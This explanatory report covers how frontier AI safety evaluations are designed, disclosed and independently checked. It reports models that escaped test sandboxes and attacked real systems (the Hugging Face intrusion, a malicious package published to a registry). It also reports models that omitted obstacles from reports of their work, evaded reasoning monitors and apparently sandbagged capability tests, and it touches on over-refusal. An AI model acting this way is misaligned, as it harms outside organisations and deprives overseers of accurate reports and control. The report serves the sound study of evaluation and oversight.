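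Both kinds of validity are open to question in biological risk tests. For *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed providers' model cards. It found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that these tests are easy to compare and interpret. But a model can know a lot of biology and still be little help in a laboratory.

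In a paper on how to design better safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test's result can change with small design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answers are arranged. Two of the paper's main criticisms concern refusal rates and single-prompt tests.

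A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but declining is not always the right response. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a refusal test but may fail to support someone in a crisis or direct them to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends answering legitimate questions while withholding operational details that could enable harm. Evaluators therefore have to count false refusals as well as harmful answers. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* applies the same principle to research on how AI affects its users, and asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

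Single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and adapt to the replies. If the tested model gives an inappropriate response at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

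If one inappropriate reply fails a whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of being inappropriate, the model would fail about 10% of conversations with five replies and 33% of those with 20. Evaluators should therefore use the same number of turns when they compare models. They also need to check that the simulated user behaves plausibly, because an unrealistic user would make the results a weaker guide to how the model behaves with real people.

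When Conley and Chang of the technology company Cisco tested frontier models over multiple turns, every model had some failures. The lowest failure rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but they support Anthropic's argument that passing a single-prompt test is not enough.

Anthropic warns that models used as judges may overlook harmful information, prefer long responses or favour models from their own developer. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Conversations are harder to grade than single answers. A judge that works well on single replies may miss harm spread across several, so multi-turn testing needs its own comparison with human graders.

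### Why harmful text is not the same as added harm

Most red-teaming exercises end when the model produces something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this leaves open the most important question, which is whether the output makes it easier for someone to cause harm. The output may be inaccurate, too difficult to use or freely available online. Red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

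They propose measuring the uplift ratio:

**U = performance with AI / performance without AI**

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, while a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it as without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone, in addition to the two groups in an ordinary uplift study, to see whether people contribute anything or simply pass on its answers.

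The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it can be misleading unless both rates are also given. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% has the same ratio as one from 10% to 50%, but the second adds far more successful attempts. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite as soon as one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have made a previously impossible task possible, but in a small study a single success could also be luck.

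In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory. One group had access to AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The uplift ratio was about 0.8, so there was no sign that the models helped people complete the work.

This is better evidence about real laboratory work than a high score on a biology benchmark, but very few people succeeded in either group (four of 77 with AI and five of 76 without it). A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have greatly reduced the chance of success or nearly tripled it.

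Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size according to the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold uplift as an example. With a baseline of 6.6%, a standard calculation gives fewer than 60 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. The trial had enough participants for this, but it would have needed about 320 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices but cannot rule out a smaller one that might still be dangerous.

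The result also applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Experts may use the same advice more effectively, and novices may improve as they become more familiar with the models. Newer models may help more, and the trial provides no evidence about agents that can plan work or operate equipment. An all-or-nothing measure can also miss people who got further with AI but did not finish.

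Testing dangerous activities directly would be unethical, so researchers use safer substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking whether performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before applying the results to a real threat. Because human trials can take months, they also suggest using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from minor model updates. These forecasts could help a provider decide when to run another trial, but they may be wrong for a model with a new kind of ability.

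### When the test environment reaches the real world

An evaluation of hacking ability needs an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, where the model can attack practice targets without reaching real systems. If the isolation fails, the test can harm outsiders, and the score may become meaningless because the model can look up answers or attack something outside the task. The risk is greater when evaluators disable safeguards to measure what the model can do.

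In several 2026 evaluations, models reached real systems. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models reached real systems from environments run by third parties. In one case, a model solved a security challenge by publishing a malicious software package to a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the activity.

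A rate of three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, is not very reassuring. A single run affected several outside machines, and Anthropic found the cases only when it later reviewed its records. The rate also depends on how many of the runs used a faulty environment.

OpenAI had a similar problem in a test with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the public internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model treated the real site as part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Providers that rely on the same evaluator can therefore have the same problem without knowing it.

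The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. The agents escaped an internal test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that controlled their access to software packages, and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, which involved four accounts on four outside services.

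Treating the Irregular and Hugging Face incidents as the same kind of escape would exaggerate the first or play down the second. In the Irregular test, the model had been told it had no internet access and believed it was still inside the exercise, so the attack is weak evidence that it would knowingly target a real company. At Hugging Face, the agents broke through a barrier, which is strong evidence of their hacking ability and a more serious warning about their behaviour.

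Irregular fixed the faulty scenario and notified the affected parties. SC Media reports that Irregular has also worked on its setup documentation, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discusses steps the company took before and after the incidents to put safety ahead of speed. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed it.

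Anthropic now expects more from outside evaluators too. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that they should run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the access keys must stay outside it.

Before a test, the evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails, because a written assurance of isolation isn't enough, as the Irregular case shows. Fictional targets should use domain names reserved for testing, which can't belong to a real organisation. The evaluator should repeat these checks after any change to the environment, because a new tool or network setting can open a route to the internet.

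If a fault in the test environment is discovered after testing, detailed logs let the evaluator identify which earlier tests used the faulty environment. SC Media recommends recording the date of each run, the model and its safeguards, the targets, the harness version, and the network rules in force. Customers can require these records by contract. Logs don't prevent an escape, so high-risk tests also need a person or automated system that can stop a run in progress.

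Stronger isolation can make a test less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, and an agent without it may fail a task it could otherwise complete. A bare sandbox may also make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. Evaluators can put copies of websites and software repositories inside the sandbox, but must keep them current and convincing. If they leave out something the agent needs, a failure may reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

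## How providers describe their evaluation methods

People outside a provider rarely see its tests. They see documents in which the provider describes the tests and what it concluded from them. These documents have different purposes, so a reader who looks in the wrong one may mistakenly conclude that the evidence does not exist.

### Four kinds of document

A frontier safety framework, such as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers a provider's models in general. It shows what the company has promised to do but contains no evidence about a particular model. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026, so a reader also has to know which version applied when the company released a given model.

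A system card, which Google calls a model card, reports on one model or a small group of related ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes its purpose as providing essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google's cards only summarise the tests for severe risks, and the full results are in separate safety reports. A reader who compares a Gemini card with a long OpenAI card could therefore underestimate how much Google has published.

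In a risk report, a provider assesses how dangerous a model is and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A fully structured argument, with evidence for each step, is often called a safety case. Unlike a system card, which can list dozens of results without explaining what they mean together, a safety case has to connect its results to a conclusion. Its argument can therefore fail even if every number in it is correct. Anthropic published a separate report on 10 February 2026 about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and added links to it in the model's *System Card* (2026). The card had been public since at least 6 February, so its first readers could not check the report's longer argument.

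Documentation for customers is usually shorter. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards in a table. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra consists of seven points, which also open the system card in nearly identical form. In the card, the point on alignment has an extra sentence directing readers to an explanation of what the results show, including how evaluation awareness limits them. Customers who read only the launch page see the favourable result without this warning.

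These documents are more useful if they appear on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul a year earlier to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but it still had not published a card a week later. Google may well have done the tests, but early customers had to rely on its statement that it had.

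### What recent cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has separate sections on dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names, each with a different level of safeguards.

The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with nine questions that matter when interpreting a test. It draws on several cards from each company, so any one card may not contain everything in a column.

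| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | GPT-6.2: separate threat models for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement | Opus 4.8: tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment |
| Version tested and released | GPT-5.5: results also used for GPT-5.5 Pro, with extra tests in some areas | Opus 4.6: search for sandbagging covered the final model and two partly trained versions |
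| Safeguards on or off | Astra: off in jailbreak tests, on in tests for users under 18 | Opus 4.6: prompt injection tested both ways |
| Attacker effort | Astra: jailbreak results for different numbers of attempts | Opus 4.6: up to 200 prompt injection attempts |
| Sample size and uncertainty | Astra: 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak tests | Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios |
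| Judge validation | GPT-5.2: some apparent failures traced to the grader | Sonnet 4.6: scores corrected after a better check for cheating |
| Validity checks | Astra: attackers that played no part in its training | Opus 4.6: 1,000 transcripts searched for sandbagging or refusals |
| Outside testers named | Astra: UK AISI, Apollo Research and Gray Swan | Opus 4.5: Gray Swan |
| Unfavourable results | GPT-6.2: less resistance to jailbreaks and more evaluation awareness | Sonnet 5: higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models |

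The entries show that both companies address all nine questions somewhere, though not necessarily for every test. Readers cannot infer one test's sample size from another's, and a provider may have done work that it left out of a card.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) groups safety-relevant behaviour under malicious use and loss of control. It separately assesses dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together. Results for one mode may not apply to the other, so readers need to know which one xAI used in each test.

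Google is unusually open about the weakness of its threat model for these weapons in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker enough help to cause severe additional harm. It used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, but calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. Google uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to focus on. This is reasonable, because rough estimates can show that one scenario is much worse than another even if neither figure is accurate.

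Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card, last updated on 13 October 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's frontier model. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google's Gemini documentation separates content safety from advanced capabilities. A good result on offensive or otherwise prohibited content therefore should not reassure a reader about biological weapons.

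Meta publishes a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns providers' disclosures into trading cards, includes newer versions of Muse Spark as well as Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta has released for anyone to download. For such open-weight models, tests without safeguards matter most, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the provider's filters and monitoring, and can train the model further to weaken its refusals.

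### Which version did the provider test?

A model's name is often not enough to identify what was tested. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, because both use the same underlying model. The Pro setting uses more computing power to work on an answer in parallel, and OpenAI tests it separately where it thinks this could materially affect the risk. Reusing the GPT-5.5 results saves work, but it makes the safety evidence for Pro depend on OpenAI's judgement about where the difference matters.

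For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning level available to users, because this represents most use. It ran the capability tests at the highest level to find the most the model could do. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but the safety results don't show how the model behaves when it reasons for longer, which is how people are likely to use it for difficult tasks.

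Outside tests can differ even more from the released product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and had to find and exploit a way in on their own. According to RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*, a Russian-language news report, the institute spent five months developing the test and expected it to remain difficult for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

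OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version launched with stricter safeguards. The result is still as worrying as evidence of capability, but $50 can't be taken as the cost of attacking a company with the public product.

### Why scores from different cards may not match

Providers often change their tests between models. OpenAI evaluates Astra on Production Benchmarks, built from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. OpenAI introduced them because the older tests had become too easy. Error rates on these benchmarks are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI warns readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

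Removing easy questions has a similar effect. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted a public jailbreak test called StrongReject and left out examples on which all its models, even old ones, were consistently safe. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and every model passes 800 of them. If a new model fails 20 of the others, its failure rate is 2% on the full test and 10% on the filtered one. Both figures are correct, but comparing the 10% with another provider's unfiltered result would be misleading.

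The faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse on this test than its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader caused some of the errors. This kind of check is more convincing if reviewers also examine answers that the grader marked as safe.

Providers also correct cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally gave a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. An improved check for cheating then found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score to 74.01%, and gave enough detail for readers to check the change.

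OpenAI's change log for Astra shows that, within four weeks of publication, the company corrected scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, updated some of its alignment evaluations and clarified how they related to the model's training. It also added appendices on other models and a new product. A figure cited from a system card therefore needs a date, because the provider may later revise it.

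### Following a claim to its evidence

Samadi suggests in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that readers should be able to follow a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the provider's protections, and finally to the remaining risk. If a link is missing, readers have to trust the provider's judgement, even if the document is candid and detailed. The easiest way to find a missing link is to start with the claim and work backwards.

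OpenAI claims on its launch page for Astra that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", including in longer interactions. OpenAI supports this claim with two kinds of test in the system card. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then measured how often each model refused to help.

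This test puts the older models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that worked against the older model, that model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse about 90, which makes the newer model seem far safer. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected lower refusal rates from the earlier models for this reason.

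Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This helps check whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks or has only learned to recognise those from its training. It doesn't address another limitation, which is that the attackers designed their prompts to break earlier models.

The second test is stronger evidence. Automated attackers hold a conversation with each model and adapt to its answers, so they don't depend on prompts that worked against an older model. The tested model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt, and OpenAI reports how the result changes with more attempts. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones it used in training. Astra did better than earlier models, which directly supports the claim about longer interactions.

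OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards, so the results apply only to the model itself. Evidence about the whole product has to come from other tests, such as the outside campaign described earlier.

The card's figures on prompt injection need a similar check because they are rates per query, not per task. Astra raised the defence's success rate from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a large improvement, since the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

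In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, because Anthropic already has more capable models. It makes a similar comparison in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of comparison as a possible first check.

To check the claim, a reader needs evidence that the other model is more capable in the relevant areas, and that model's risk assessment. The reader also has to compare the two models' safeguards. Fable 5.1, for example, the version of Anthropic's model for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a provider considered a powerful model acceptable only because of such safeguards, a somewhat weaker model without them could be more dangerous.

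Comparing capabilities also provides little evidence of how a model tends to behave. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. "Very low" is a judgement based on evidence, and readers can't follow how Anthropic got from the evidence to the rating unless it also explains what would have led it to a different one.

### When the results disagree

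The results for GPT-6.2 Astra show why it matters whether a card includes outside tests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability and made a little progress on those for Critical capability. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found that some results improved and others worsened, while two experts considered the model weak at thinking up threats.

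OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. Thezvi suspects the model recognised the tests and underperformed. This is possible, since OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra, but differences in the tasks or in elicitation could also explain the results. If the card had included only OpenAI's own tests, readers would have had much less reason to question the apparent lack of progress.

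Readers cannot tell from the ratings alone how OpenAI weighed the conflicting evidence. But the company has begun preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, and is developing four scenarios for a more detailed analysis. This is a sensible precaution if the tests may be underestimating the model's capabilities.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It used five tests in two stages. In the first stage, the models had to find out why OpenAI's own research experiments had failed and write faster programs for one of its chips. The second stage covered longer tasks, such as training a small language model more quickly or improving an existing one with limited time and computing power. Thezvi thinks these tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. Outsiders would find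 that experience much harder to check than the test results.

The card also contains results that could have counted against release. Both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. In response, OpenAI made the models more cautious about high-risk requests, expanded its monitoring, and limited access to a version with fewer cyber refusals, then released the models.

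Unfavourable results therefore affected the safeguards but did not prevent the release. Whether that was the right decision depends partly on what OpenAI would have considered too dangerous to release. A card is more informative if the provider states that threshold before testing, because it is easier to find reasons to accept a bad result after seeing it.

### STREAM and audit cards

Two proposals from 2025 aim to make such gaps easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they provide a three-page template. Their criteria fall into six groups:

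| Group | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which harm the test concerns and what result would be worrying |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions there are and how the evaluator scores them |
| Elicitation | Which version the evaluator tested, with which safeguards and how much effort |
| Model performance | The score and its uncertainty |
| Baseline | How people or other models perform |
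| Interpretation | What the provider concluded and what would have changed its mind |

STREAM measures how well a provider reports a test, not how safe the model is. A provider could follow it closely and reveal that its test was poor, which would still help readers more than an unexplained high score.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attacks meant to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which someone could use to train a copy without the same safeguards. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

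The threat and the attackers' goal are clear, and the earlier model provides a baseline. But the percentages alone don't show how precise the result is. A rate of 0.2% could mean one success in 500 attempts, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 1.1%. It could also mean 20 successes in 10,000, with an interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Either would be a large improvement on 54.0%, but the difference matters if attackers can try thousands of times.

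The comparison also changes both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI could see how much each contributed by testing the old model with the new safeguards. A deployer who plans to keep using the old model would particularly want to know this.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every evaluation report describe six things: who the auditors are, what the evaluation covers, which methods they used, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. In the existing reports the paper examines, most evaluators left out important information such as their backgrounds, conflicts of interest or type of access to the model.

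This information can change how much a reader should trust a result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on the company's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts let a reader calculate the rates, 38% and 15%, and see that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An audit card would add who paid for the evaluation, what access Irregular had and whether OpenAI could influence the published text.

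STREAM helps readers judge whether a result supports a conclusion about the model, and audit cards help them judge whether the evaluator was in a position to find and report unfavorable results. Neither can replace access to the evidence, because a provider or evaluator can fill in every field and still make a mistake.

### How much detail should providers withhold?

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything about their evaluations, and the strongest is the risk of misuse. An attacker could use a detailed account of a biological test to learn which steps are difficult and how to overcome them, and reports of working jailbreaks carry a similar risk.

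Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in a later model's training data. OpenAI's use of unfamiliar attackers to test Astra would lose much of its value if developers could train their models on the attackers' prompts.

Some material is commercially sensitive. One of the self-improvement tests uses code and logs from OpenAI's failed research experiments, which could be valuable to competitors. Another company could use full records of a model's reasoning to train its own model. OpenAI argues that this is also a safety problem, because the new model may lack the original's safeguards. Tests based on real conversations also raise privacy concerns for users.

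These reasons mostly justify keeping a test's contents secret, and are much weaker reasons for concealing its design. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a provider used 300 prompts, tested the final version, switched off the filters and had two experts check the grader. Irregular, for example, has published exact counts without revealing how to solve any challenge.

If an exact number is sensitive, a range may be enough. Suppose a provider reports a failure rate of 10% and says the test had between 100 and 200 independent prompts. The 95% interval is about 5% to 17% with 100 prompts and 7% to 15% with 200, so readers would learn almost as much as from the exact number of prompts. A provider can also describe the kinds of task in a test, or publish a harmless example that resembles the real ones.

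However, summaries can be ambiguous. "Expert-level biology questions" could mean questions about dangerous laboratory work or ordinary university exams. An average can hide a serious weakness in one area, and the provider chooses which results to summarise. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a missing detail would help attackers, help competitors or embarrass the provider.

Confidential review can partly address this problem. A qualified outsider examines the full material and publishes an opinion on whether the provider's summary is fair. This works only if the reviewer has enough access and can disagree in public. Outside review also matters because much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, as Business Standard notes.

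The case for secrecy is strongest for working attacks, dangerous protocols and test questions the provider wants to reuse, and weakest for the model version, the state of the safeguards, the sample size and the accuracy of the judge. Trade secret claims are harder to assess because the provider decides what counts as a trade secret and also benefits from withholding it. A provider can at least state what it left out and why, so that readers know whether it is withholding a result or never ran the test.

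## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and say

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a provider will not publish, but only on terms the provider has accepted. Those terms determine which questions the evaluator can answer and how much of the answer reaches the public, so equally skilled evaluators working under different terms may produce reports of very different value.

### What outside testing can add

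Outside testing can confirm a provider's claim, show whether the claim survives a different method, or supply expertise that the provider lacks.

The nonprofit METR compared part of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but it questioned a judgement behind that conclusion because it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement matters because safety frameworks tie their protections to thresholds.

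METR also tested how well a finding held up under other methods. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. All of these estimates point to some acceleration, but the main interval alone would have made the lower ones look very unlikely.

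Outside specialists can also use their own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of the model's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking ability. The company describes such work as open-ended testing, in which the outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own assessment. This is more informative than having an outsider rerun the provider's test, because a rerun would mostly catch errors in how the test was carried out.

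### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Evaluators often classify access by how much of the model's inner workings they can see. These categories are loosely defined, and one project may combine several.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's or product's answers to chosen inputs | An attack works, or the model can complete a task |
| Gray-box | Some inside information, such as raw reasoning, monitor decisions or earlier versions | Which safeguard failed, or when a behaviour appeared during training |
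| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability, or whether internal signals contradict the written reasoning |

Black-box access is enough to prove that a jailbreak works, but it gives much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because refusals and sandbagging can hide one. The outside testers of GPT-5.6 had gray-box access to its safeguards and could read the safety monitor's reasoning, but that reasoning could not show them whether the model recognised the test without mentioning it. White-box access lets researchers look for such recognition in the model's internal activity, although they can misread that activity.

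Even with complete access to a model, including its weights, an evaluator can't confirm a claim about the company. To check a provider's claim that it monitors all internal use of its models, for example, an evaluator needs logs, source code and conversations with the staff who run the monitoring.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model just before release come too late for some of the worst risks. By then, a misaligned model might already have done damage during internal use or tampered with the training of its successor. Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It therefore wants evaluators embedded in the company, with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research would benefit from this arrangement, but its argument about timing is sound.

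Evaluators also need ways to hide private test questions from the provider whose servers run the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in such an arrangement. The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. This secrecy protects the test but gives the evaluator no extra insight into the model.

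### Who controls the work

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, according to Bot Mutiny, but it received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are a much weaker incentive than a fee. An evaluator that refuses both still needs the provider's permission to evaluate its models again.

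Whoever sets the scope of an evaluation can keep the worst problems out of the report without editing it. An evaluator may be free to criticise a provider's deception tests but have no right to ask whether the provider acted on the results. A report that finds no problems is then little evidence about anything outside the agreed questions.

Interviews raise a similar problem. Suppose ten of a company's 200 researchers know about a serious fault. If an evaluator interviews 15 researchers chosen at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the ten is about 55%. If the company chooses the 15, it can reduce the chance to zero, even unintentionally, by offering the people who usually speak for each project. An evaluator who can follow up a researcher's remark by talking to that researcher's colleagues will probably do better than random selection.

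A provider can control publication through a veto, which lets it block an evaluator's report, or through a right to redact, which only lets it remove parts. Heavy redaction may still leave readers unable to check the report's conclusion. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

In METR's study of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers see how much they have to take on trust.

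Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

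### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic describes this access as broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

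UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material was removed and say whether it considers the removal justified.

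METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without the company's approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can therefore say it works with independent evaluators whether or not it can veto what they publish. Anthropic also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and says it is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

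METR published the study of research speed three weeks after the embedded programme was announced. McCandlish says that the study began well before the programme and is separate from it. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models for the study. Anthropic also had much broader rights to redact the study than it has under the embedded agreement. The study is therefore poor evidence of how that agreement will work. An embedded report that includes a finding Anthropic dislikes, with enough detail to check it, would be better evidence.

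Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he argues, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. If Krell is right, METR can cover less, but that is not a reason to prefer less access. The comparison is also weak because Anthropic's programme is voluntary, whereas a bank can't withdraw its regulator's authority.

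### OpenAI's four agreements

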